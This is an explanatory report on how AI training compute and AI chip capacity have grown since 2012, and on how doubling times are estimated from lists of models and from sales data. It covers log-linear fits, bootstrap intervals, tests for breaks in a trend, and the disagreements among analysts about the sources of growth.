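# Doubling times in AI compute, and what a constant growth rate can show about its causes

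## What is being measured when AI compute is said to double every few months?

Compute means computing power, the arithmetic that computers do to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model and to run it whenever someone uses it. The amount used to train the largest language models has grown about ten-thousandfold since 2020, and people who follow this growth usually state it as a doubling time. Many of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the doubling time at 5.2 months for the compute used to train frontier language models (here the five with the most training compute at their date) and at nine months for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Both rates are described as the growth of "AI compute", but the first is for individual training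 runs and the second is for chip sales across the industry.

### FLOP, chips and training runs

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Epoch AI puts xAI's later Grok 4 at about 5×10^26. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, and multiplying that speed by time gives a number of FLOP.

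Developers train models on AI chips, processors that do many of these operations in parallel. Nvidia designs the largest share, and Google and Amazon design their own. Chips have become more expensive with each generation, but their price-performance, the computing power a buyer gets per dollar spent on chips, has risen. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016, at $5,700, with its H100 of 2022, at $34,000. The H100 cost six times as much and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so each chip did roughly a hundred times as much computation (author's arithmetic). Some of the past decade's progress came from using fewer bits per number. Chips now calculate with 8 or even 4 bits where 32 used to be common, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput.

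Where a developer does not publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it in one of two ways. One way starts from the size of the model and its data. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per parameter per token, two for running the model on the token and four for working out how to adjust the parameters:

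training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An invented model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5×10^11) × 10^13 = 3×10^25 FLOP. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, run for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. They perform about 3.5×10^25 FLOP, which is close to the other invented figure, as it should be if both describe the same model. Outsiders often have to guess the number of tokens or the length of the run.

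Epoch AI counts its "confident" compute estimates as accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. At a growth rate of 5x a year, frontier compute grows by a factor of 3 in about eight months (author's arithmetic), so even confident estimates may not be enough to tell which of two models from the same season used more compute. Errors of that size matter much less over a period in which compute grows by a factor of thousands.

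### Growth at a constant proportional rate

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Call the starting value C₀ and the growth factor, the number by which the quantity multiplies in one year, g. After t years the value is

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

Taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition:

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

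This is the equation of a straight line in t. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 10 to 100 takes up the same space as the step from 100 to 1,000, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line's slope, log₁₀ g, is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year. A bend in the line means the proportional growth rate has changed.

The doubling time follows from setting g^t equal to 2. In months it is 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

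- At 5x a year, 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 gives 5.2 months, and log₁₀ 5 gives 0.70 OOM a year.
- At 2.5x a year, 12 × 0.693 / 0.916 gives 9.1 months, which Epoch AI rounds to nine, and log₁₀ 2.5 gives 0.40 OOM a year.

The three forms carry the same information but give different impressions. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x a year for the growth of frontier training compute. The equivalent doubling times, 6.0 and 4.6 months, look close, but over five years the first produces about a thousandfold increase and the second nearly an eight-thousandfold one (author's arithmetic).

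### Four quantities under one name

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Three other quantities also called AI compute are speeds, usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

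New capacity is the computing power of the chips sold in a period, such as a quarter. Installed capacity is the computing power of all chips in use at a given time. Epoch AI approximates installed capacity with a running total of deliveries, which includes some chips not yet installed in a data centre and others that have been retired. Retirements probably matter little while sales grow this fast, because the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock. In January 2026 the total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

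Another measure is the computing capacity of the largest single data centre, which affects how big a training run can be at one site. As of November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| Quantity | Unit | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
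| Training compute of frontier language models | FLOP | 5x a year since 2020 | 5.2 months |
| New capacity, per quarter | H100-equivalents | 2.5x a year since 2024 | 9 months |
| Installed capacity | H100-equivalents | 2.6x, second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 8.7 months* |
| Largest single data centre | H100-equivalents | 3.3x a year* since August 2024 | 7 months |

*Author's conversion.

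By the author's rough calculation, the world's AI chips in January 2026, equivalent to 15 million H100s, could have done all the arithmetic of Grok 4's training in about twelve hours. This assumes that an H100 peaks at 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, though no real training run could spread over all those chips. Because a single run uses such a small share of the world's capacity, the compute of the largest runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for years, as long as developers keep giving a single run more chips or more time.

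### Why installed capacity slows later than new capacity

New and installed capacity are easy to confuse, and their growth rates diverge whenever sales growth speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly 6x in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s, and have grown about 2.5x a year since. The example below applies those two rates to a hypothetical stock of chips, year by year.

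| Year | New capacity | Its growth | Installed capacity at year's end | Its growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | | 48 | |
| 2 | 240 | 6x | 288 | 6x |
| 3 | 600 | 2.5x | 888 | 3.1x |
| 4 | 1,500 | 2.5x | 2,388 | 2.7x |
| 5 | 3,750 | 2.5x | 6,138 | 2.6x |

Growth in new capacity slows all at once in year 3, but growth in installed capacity takes several years to fall to the same rate. This is because the stock's growth factor in any year is a weighted average of that year's growth factor for new capacity and the stock's own growth factor from the year before. The weights are the shares of the previous year's stock that were new and old, respectively. In year 3 they are 240/288 and 48/288, which gives (0.833 × 2.5) + (0.167 × 6) = 3.1. The lag is shorter when growth is faster, because more of the stock is new.

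The real figures fit this pattern. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world's total capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. In the year to the second quarter of 2026 it grew 2.6x, close to the 2.5x growth in new capacity. Someone who charted only the stock would see growth slow gently over several years, and might look for a gradual cause. The sales figures suggest a much more abrupt change around the start of 2024. Such a change in a series' growth rate at a particular date is called a structural break, and adding up the sales makes it look gradual.

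### The rate depends on the unit

An H100-equivalent measures peak operations per second, as given in a chip's specification. That is a reasonable measure for a chip that mainly does arithmetic, but inference (running a finished model to answer requests) is often limited by how fast the chip can fetch the model's parameters and the text so far from memory, or by how fast the many chips running a large model can exchange data. For this reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

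Later in November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to the chip sales data. Installed capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The same stock of chips grew only 2.6x over that year when measured in peak 8-bit operations. The doubling times are 5.5 and 8.7 months respectively (author's arithmetic).

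The gap comes from a change in the mix of chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300, from Nvidia's recent Blackwell family, scores eight times as high as the older H200, a far bigger lead than it has in peak computing power. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the world's agentic inference capacity but only 50 per cent of its peak computing power.

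The 90 per cent range for the 4.6x growth factor is 4.2x to 5.1x. This range reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, but the index doesn't account for the maturity of software. When Epoch AI checked the index on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth factor doesn't change. But programmers have had longer to tune software for older chips, so those chips quite possibly come closer to their predicted throughput, in which case 4.6x is too high.

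The 4.6x growth of the stock is also a comparison of two dates, and the pace may not last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3x as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier. By the same averaging as in the table of invented chips, the stock's growth should now fall towards 3.3x unless sales growth speeds up again. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown, partly because it estimates that the next step, from Nvidia's GB300 to its VR200, will bring a gain of about 2.2x per chip, compared with 8x from the H200 to the GB300.

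### Two inferences from growth rates

People draw two kinds of conclusion from rates like these. One is that a steady rate implies a stable mechanism, meaning a process that generates the trend and is known well enough to say what would change it. They reason that if training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, something must be keeping it at that pace and will probably continue to.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023. But it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. The annual figure is an average over both periods, and it would be hard to identify any process that ran at that rate throughout.

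Equal growth rates are also weak evidence that one quantity drives another or that both share a cause. For example, Epoch AI estimates that chips' computation per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and their computation per watt about every 2.7 years. These two trends do share a cause, because denser transistors and lower-precision arithmetic raise the number of operations a chip can do, which is the numerator of both ratios. But we know this from how chips work. The similar doubling times add little evidence, since those of two unrelated quantities could be just as close.

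## How is a doubling time calculated from a list of AI models, and why have analysts disagreed?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers using overlapping lists of AI models published doubling times of 3.4 months, about six months and more than two years for training compute. They estimated each model's compute in much the same way. Their results differed mostly because they included different models and chose different start and end dates.

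### A fit to six models

The standard method, called a log-linear fit, is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date. The analyst first chooses which models to include. The six below were all large for their time, and their dates and compute come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. This report's author chose the six and did the arithmetic.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Years since AlexNet (t) | log₁₀ of compute (y) |
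|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7×10^17 | 0 | 17.67 |
| Seq2Seq LSTM | September 2014 | 5.6×10^19 | 1.94 | 19.75 |
| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6×10^21 | 3.99 | 21.82 |
| T5-11B | October 2019 | 3.3×10^22 | 7.06 | 22.52 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 7.66 | 23.49 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 9.51 | 24.40 |

The developers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, published enough detail for outsiders to estimate its training compute both from the hardware and from the number of operations. Amodei and Hernandez did both in OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*. Two graphics processors with a peak of 1.58×10^12 FLOP/s each, running for five and a half days at an assumed 33 per cent utilisation, perform 5.0×10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations in the network over 90 passes through 1.2 million images gives 4.7×10^17 FLOP. The two methods do not always agree so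 closely, and Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 or 3. Estimates can also differ by a factor of two if they count operations differently. Epoch AI's database, according to Our World in Data, treats a multiplication combined with an addition as two FLOP rather than one.

The best-fitting line is the one that makes the squared vertical distances between the models and the line add up to as little as possible. Its slope is

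slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the last two columns, 5.03 and 21.61. The sums come to 44.6 and 67.0, so the slope is 0.666 OOM a year. That is a growth factor of 10^0.666, or 4.6x a year, and a doubling time of 12 × 0.301 / 0.666 = 5.4 months.

A different six models would have given a different slope. Analysts often use the bootstrap to estimate how much the slope would vary. It imitates new samples by drawing from the list itself. They draw six models at random with replacement, so PaLM may come up twice and AlexNet not at all, and fit a new line. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times, and the range of the middle 95 per cent of the slopes is the 95 per cent interval.

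### Three eras, and a threshold chosen by eye

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to advance the state of the art and meet a test of notability, such as having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and, in each one, multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for errors in the estimates.

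| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The random factor has little effect on these intervals because training compute varies so much between models. On Epoch AI's current list, the models published in 2017 alone range from 2.3×10^15 to 8.4×10^20 FLOP, a more than 300,000-fold difference. A twofold error in one model's estimate is small by comparison, and independent errors in many models tend to cancel.

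The split between regular and large-scale models matters more. Sevilla and colleagues made it using a Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a model's log compute lies above or below the average of models published around the same time. They dropped models more than two standard deviations below the average, and classed models from 2016 on as large-scale if they scored above 0.76. They had first marked the large-scale models by looking at the chart, and then chose 0.76 because it would pick out those models automatically, not on any theoretical basis.

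They acknowledged this and tried other thresholds on the data for 2016 to 2022. At 0.76, 20 models counted as large-scale, and their compute doubled every 10.3 months. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 added six models and gave a doubling time of 10.7 months. At 0.54, there were 32 models and the doubling time was 11.6 months. The doubling time for regular-scale models went from 6.0 months to 6.7. Sevilla and colleagues call these differences small, which is true relative to the intervals.

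But each of these thresholds assumes that there are two groups, and the check tests only where to divide them. If log compute followed a single bell curve around the trend, about 22 per cent of models would lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above it. In the check, 20 of 83 did, or 24 per cent (author's arithmetic), so the size of the large-scale group is no evidence that it is a separate population. Better evidence comes from the budgets of companies that began to spend far more on single projects around 2016. Sevilla and colleagues say they aren't confident in the distinction.

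### From 3.4 months to six

Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which later forecasters used to project the cost of training. They fitted this rate to 15 systems, according to Sevilla and colleagues. They chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. Compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017. That is 18.2 doublings in 60.6 months, or one every 3.3 months (author's arithmetic), so the first and last systems alone give almost the published rate.

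In a 2019 addendum to OpenAI's analysis, Sastry and colleagues added older systems going back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. They claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for the old systems, but that is enough to estimate a doubling time over half a century. Their result is close to the 21.3 months in *Three Eras*. Nobody in this dispute doubts that growth sped up around 2010 or 2012.

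The disagreement is about the years after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues tested this by restricting their data to the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017. Compute for the 31 systems in that window, a larger sample than OpenAI's, doubled every 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2, which is close to the OpenAI figure. Extending the fit to February 2022 lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months.

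They suggest that either a single trend slowed down after 2017 or a few companies started a separate large-scale trend in late 2015. They prefer the second explanation, in which Amodei and Hernandez got a steep line by fitting one trend to both the older, smaller systems and the new, larger ones.

Neither reading quite accounts for the fitted numbers. Fitted separately, all systems up to December 2017 doubled every 3.7 months and all later ones every 4.5 months, yet a single fit to both periods gives 5.7 months, which is slower than either. This is possible only because the second line starts at about 5×10^19 FLOP, well below the 10^21 or so where the first ends. Taken literally, the two lines mean that the typical system's compute fell by a factor of twenty at the end of 2017. A more likely explanation is that the later part of the list holds a larger share of small systems. If so, some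 of the apparent slowdown from 3.7 to 5.7 months comes from a change in which systems were listed.

### The leverage of AlphaGo Zero

Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, argued that the fast trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. He looked only at the largest training runs, whose compute doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than doubled over the next three years. By 2021, staying on the OpenAI line would have required a model trained with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

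His comparison depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, the previous record holder. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute, which over 31 months amounts to one doubling every four and a half years (author's arithmetic). Sevilla and colleagues summarise his finding more cautiously as a doubling time of over two years. But AlphaGo Zero had an unusually large budget. Sevilla and colleagues quote outside estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero and about $4.6 million for GPT-3.

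How much a model affects a regression's slope depends on how far its date is from the average date, because the slope formula multiplies the model's height above the average by that distance. The next table adds AlphaGo Zero to parts of the six-model example, using the 2×10^23 FLOP that analysts estimated at the time.

| Models fitted | Doubling time without AlphaGo Zero | Doubling time with it |
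|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Seq2Seq LSTM, GNMT | 3.5 months | 3.3 months |
| T5-11B, GPT-3, PaLM | 5.1 months | 13.7 months |
| All six | 5.4 months | 5.4 months |

*Author's calculations.*

AlphaGo Zero is consistent with fast growth when it is the last point in a series, but it makes later growth look slow when it is the first. In the full list, it sits far above the trend line but has no effect on the slope because its date is almost exactly the average. An analyst writing in 2018 had it at the end of the series, and one writing in 2021 was likely to start from it, so they could reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate of its compute.

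The compute estimate for a second game-playing system, DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, could have settled the matter either way. In the comments under Lyzhov's post, a reader pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4×10^24 FLOP, which would have put AlphaStar roughly on the OpenAI trend. Lyzhov's own figure was 2×10^23, because he counted 12 agents training for 44 days, while the earlier calculation assumed 600 agents training for 14 days each. Another correction, for a mix-up between chips and circuit boards, brought the figure down to 6×10^22. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 40. An error that large in one model would have little effect on a trend fitted to a hundred models, but Lyzhov's argument was about the two or three largest.

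The figure for AlphaGo Zero has since changed far more. Epoch AI's current list puts it at 6.5×10^20 FLOP, about 300 times less than before, possibly because the simulated games that produced its training data are now treated differently. Using the new figure raises the doubling time fitted to AlexNet, Seq2Seq LSTM, GNMT and AlphaGo Zero from 3.3 months to 5.1 months (author's calculation).

Sevilla and colleagues also ran into the problem when they fitted a line to record-setting models, those with more compute than any before them. They warn that outliers tend to dominate such trends. In the text of their appendix, they give a doubling time of one year for 2016 to 2022 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master included, but their table lists 8.5 months. The table's figure is probably right, since it agrees with the slope printed next to it, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and a one-year doubling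 time would need a slope of 0.3.

Without the two AlphaGo systems, the same table gives a doubling time of 7.5 months. The number of records rises from seven to nine, because later models that had fallen short of AlphaGo Zero now set records. The printed 95 per cent interval of 6.1 to 7.1 months cannot be right, because the median, 7.6, lies outside it. Judging by the interval for the slope, the upper end should be between 10 and 14 months (author's arithmetic). On this corrected reading, leaving out the two systems changes the central estimate by only a month but narrows the interval, which ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months with them included.

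### Notable models or the top ten

By 2024 the database had three times as many compute estimates, and Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* fitted lines to them using several rules for selecting models.

| Models included | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x a year | 5.9 months |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x a year | 5.0 months |
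| Large-scale, by the 2022 Z-score rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x a year | 6.4 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x a year | 3.7 months |

*Author's conversion.*

The 90 per cent intervals, 3.7x to 4.6x a year for notable models and 4.9x to 5.7x for the top ten, don't overlap. A bootstrap interval describes how much the slope would vary if the same rule had picked a somewhat different set of models. It leaves out any doubt about the rule, and here the choice of rule affects the slope more than the sampling does.

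The second and third rows are both attempts to describe the frontier, using the same database and the same years. Epoch AI now prefers the top-ten rule because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also uses it, to narrow 276 models to 45. Epoch AI has also defined frontier models as the top five, but the choice of cut-off makes little difference. Its growth factor stays between 5.15x and 5.44x for any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. In a later breakdown of training compute, Epoch AI again found no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15, and very similar results for start years from 2017 to 2019.

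Language models grew so much faster partly because they started far behind. The Transformer of June 2017, the design behind nearly all later language models, took 7.4×10^18 FLOP to train, about a thousandth of what GNMT had used nine months earlier. Developers could scale up quickly until they reached the limits that already applied to the largest models in other fields. When Epoch AI fitted a line that could bend to the ten largest language models, the bend came in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3. After that, training compute grew about 5.0x a year. The 9.5x rate describes the earlier period of catching up, so using it to predict later growth would have given too high a figure.

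The end date of the data can matter as much as the rule for choosing models. With data only up to June 2020, Epoch AI finds growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the top ten. With four more years of data, the figures are much closer, at 4.1x and 5.3x.

Epoch AI leaves out models for which it has no compute estimate, and those from companies that keep their methods secret are the most likely to be missing. If the largest models are left out more often over time, the fitted slope will be too low. Listing only notable models may have the opposite effect in recent years if new models get attention mainly for being large. Sevilla and colleagues discuss such biases but can't estimate their size, and resampling from the list can't account for models that aren't on it.

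### What R-squared leaves open

Analysts often report R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in log compute that the fitted line accounts for. R² can be high even if the growth rate changes, because almost any rising line accounts for most of the variation when a quantity grows a millionfold. For the six models in the first table, a line with a constant growth rate of 4.6x a year has an R² of 0.95. But a line through the first three models alone gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and a line through the last four gives 7.8 months (author's calculations).

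Six models are too few to prove a bend in the growth trend. On the full list of top-ten models, Epoch AI compared a straight line with lines that could bend or jump, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored better than the straight one in every bootstrap sample. Growth slowed around 2018, to 3.3x a year with the AlphaGo systems included and 4.2x without them. Across notable models as a whole, neither a bend nor a jump did reliably better than a straight line. The selection rule therefore also affects whether analysts find a structural break.

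R² is an equally poor guide to whether a trend will continue. In *Three Eras*, the compute of the seven large-scale systems between September 2015 and December 2017 doubled every 3.0 months, with an R² of 0.95. Over the next four years, the doubling time for large-scale systems was 8.7 months. R² also depends on the length of the period. For all models from 2010 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 5.6 months and an R² of 0.70. From 2016 to 2022, the doubling time is similar, at 6.7 months, but R² drops to 0.33. Compute grows less over a shorter period, so a larger share of the variation comes from differences between models of the same age.

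A fit can have a low R² and still give a narrow confidence interval if it includes enough models. Epoch AI's fit to 428 notable models since 2010 estimates growth of 4.7x a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although its R² is only 0.60. (The chart's headline figure is 4.4x.) The interval comes from the usual standard error formula, which assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others'.

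The models on the list are not independent data points. They include PaLM and three models that Google made by training PaLM further, all from 2022 and trained with 2.5×10^24 to 2.7×10^24 FLOP. Three versions of Nvidia's NVLM, with identical compute, appeared on the same day. Models of the same period also run on the same generations of chips and depend on the same few companies' budgets, so a boom can keep many of them above the trend line for years. The formula for the confidence interval treats each model as independent evidence about the slope, so the interval is too narrow.

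A simple case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the models are evenly spaced in time, each one's error has a correlation of ρ with the error before it, and the correlation fades steadily with distance. In a long series, the true standard error of the slope is then larger than the usual one by a factor of about

√((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.7 and Epoch AI's interval would widen to roughly 4.0x to 5.5x a year (author's arithmetic, with an invented correlation). An ordinary bootstrap doesn't account for this correlation, because it draws models one at a time and breaks up the clusters. Statisticians instead draw whole blocks, such as all the models from one year or one family. This keeps related models together and usually gives a wider interval.

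## Has AI compute grown at a steady rate since 2020, and what has supplied the growth?

The training compute of frontier models grew at a fairly steady rate from 2020 to mid-2025, after which public estimates become scarce. Growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was not steady, and it slowed sharply between 2023 and 2024. Fitting a single rate to the whole period hid this slowdown.

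### Training compute up to 2025

In their 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Roldán recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth in training compute. They tested this range by projecting forward from May 2020, starting with the 3×10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. At 4x a year, the largest model would use about 1×10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. At 5x, it would use 3×10^25. They estimated that GPT-4 used 2×10^25. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the projections are 4×10^25 and 8×10^25, and they estimated 5×10^25.

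This is a weak test, because both models were in the data used to estimate the 4x to 5x rate. The rates fitted to data up to June 2020 were 3.2x and 6.9x a year. Starting from GPT-3 and growing at those rates, training compute would have reached between 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP by March 2023 (author's arithmetic). GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom.

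Sevilla and Roldán also fitted separate lines to the largest models of three companies, and found growth of 5x a year for OpenAI, 5x for Google DeepMind and 7x for Meta, over periods that began between 2012 and 2017. The intervals are wide, with OpenAI's running from 3x to 10x. Estimates over short periods are even less certain. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, they found growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Over those 27 months, compute would have grown about 2.5-fold at the low end and about 260-fold at the high end (author's arithmetic). The central estimate agrees with the older trend, but the interval also allows for a large slowdown or speed-up.

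Epoch AI's current figure of 5x a year since 2020 (interval 4x to 6x) covers only language models, and its latest data are probably older than they seem. Epoch AI gives a ten-thousandfold rise for the top-five trend. That takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so a line starting in January 2020 would end around September 2025. By November 2026, the same rate would have produced a rise of about 60,000-fold (author's arithmetic). In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the frontier had kept growing at 5x a year, some model would by then have used more than 3×10^27 FLOP, over six times as much as Grok 4. Such a model may exist, since the leading companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to estimate their training compute.

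At least one sign suggests that the largest developers stopped scaling up every new model. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have found that extra training of a smaller model after its main run was a better use of resources than a larger main run. The top-five series excludes any new model that falls short of the five largest or lacks a compute estimate, so the fitted line can keep its old slope long after growth has slowed.

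The growth rate also depends on the starting point. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew 4.2x a year. Measured from Google's T5-11B, seven months earlier, the rate is 5.4x, because GPT-3 used nine times as much compute as T5-11B (author's arithmetic).

### One rate for chip sales, or two

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's total available AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, the analysts fitted this trend to the new capacity sold each quarter, although the headline describes the total stock of chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI replaced the single rate with two, roughly 6x in 2023 and about 2.5x a year since 2024.

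The two descriptions are compatible as averages. One year at 6x and two at 2.5x multiply new capacity by 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5, which averages 3.35x a year (the cube root of 37.5). The 90 per cent interval around the January estimate, 2.7x to 4.1x, contains neither 6x nor 2.5x because it expresses uncertainty about the average slope, not the range of rates that occurred. Projected three years ahead from January 2026, growth of 3.3x a year gives a 36-fold increase, while 2.5x gives a 16-fold increase.

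Even two growth rates are a simplification. The next table adds up the Nvidia and Google chips in the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales data.

| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2023 | 117,000 | |
| Second, 2023 | 245,000 | 2.1x |
| Third, 2023 | 394,000 | 1.6x |
| Fourth, 2023 | 534,000 | 1.4x |
| First, 2024 | 693,000 | 1.3x |
| Second, 2024 | 824,000 | 1.2x |
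| Third, 2024 | 1,015,000 | 1.2x |

*Author's sums.*

Sales in the fourth quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, in line with Epoch AI's 6x (some incomplete Google figures for late 2022 make the ratio slightly too high). But growth slowed in every quarter of 2023 after the spring. The change looks like a rush for H100s that faded over about a year, and the turn of the year is a convenient date for the break.

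The table leaves out other makers because that version of the data has no chips from AMD, Huawei or Amazon before 2024. They first appear in the first quarter of 2024, when they supply about 25% of the computing power counted (author's arithmetic). Some of the 3.3x may therefore have come from counting more companies. A rate that starts in 2024 avoids that problem, which is another reason to prefer it.

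### How analysts test for a break

A line that bends will always fit at least as well as a straight one, since it can stay straight if that works best. The question is whether the fit improves by more than chance would allow. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the score mentioned in the last section. Apart from a constant, it is

BIC = n × ln(average squared error) + k × ln n

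where n is the number of data points and k the number of quantities the analyst has to estimate. Lower is better. A bend adds two quantities, the new slope and the date, so it has to reduce the error enough to pay for both.

For the top-ten models between 2010 and May 2024, Sevilla and Roldán found that a bend lowered the BIC by 38, or by 21 without the two AlphaGo systems. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence. For notable models as a whole, a bend raised the BIC by 6. They also used tenfold cross-validation, which fits the line to nine-tenths of the data, predicts the remaining tenth and repeats this until every point has been predicted. For Google DeepMind's largest models, a bend lowered the BIC by 26 but slightly raised the average prediction error in cross-validation, from 1.37 to 1.42, so Sevilla and Roldán kept the straight line.

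An analyst who tries every possible date for a break in the growth rate and keeps the best one will often find some improvement in fit by luck. A textbook test for a date fixed in advance then overstates the evidence for a break. Sevilla and Roldán dealt with this partly by bootstrapping and partly by rejecting any break that left fewer than ten models on one side.

Under that last rule, no one could yet find a break in the trend of chip sales since 2024, because there are only ten or eleven quarters to divide. Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth has slowed further since then, but calls it not statistically significant. The figures vary enough from quarter to quarter that a slowdown of this size could easily appear even if the underlying growth rate were constant.

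A rough calculation shows how large a slowdown would have to be. From early 2024 to the end of 2025, the computing power bought each quarter rose by between 21 and 48 per cent on the quarter before, on the price and sales figures that Epoch AI publishes. In logarithms, these changes have a standard deviation of about 0.07. If there are five changes before a suspected break and five after it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

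0.07 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.045 per quarter

A difference of two standard errors, 0.09 a quarter, corresponds to growth falling from about 3.0x a year to 2.1x. A smaller slowdown would probably go undetected. The fall from 6x to 2.5x is 0.22 a quarter, or about five standard errors. (This is the author's arithmetic, and it treats the quarterly changes as independent, which makes the test too lenient.)

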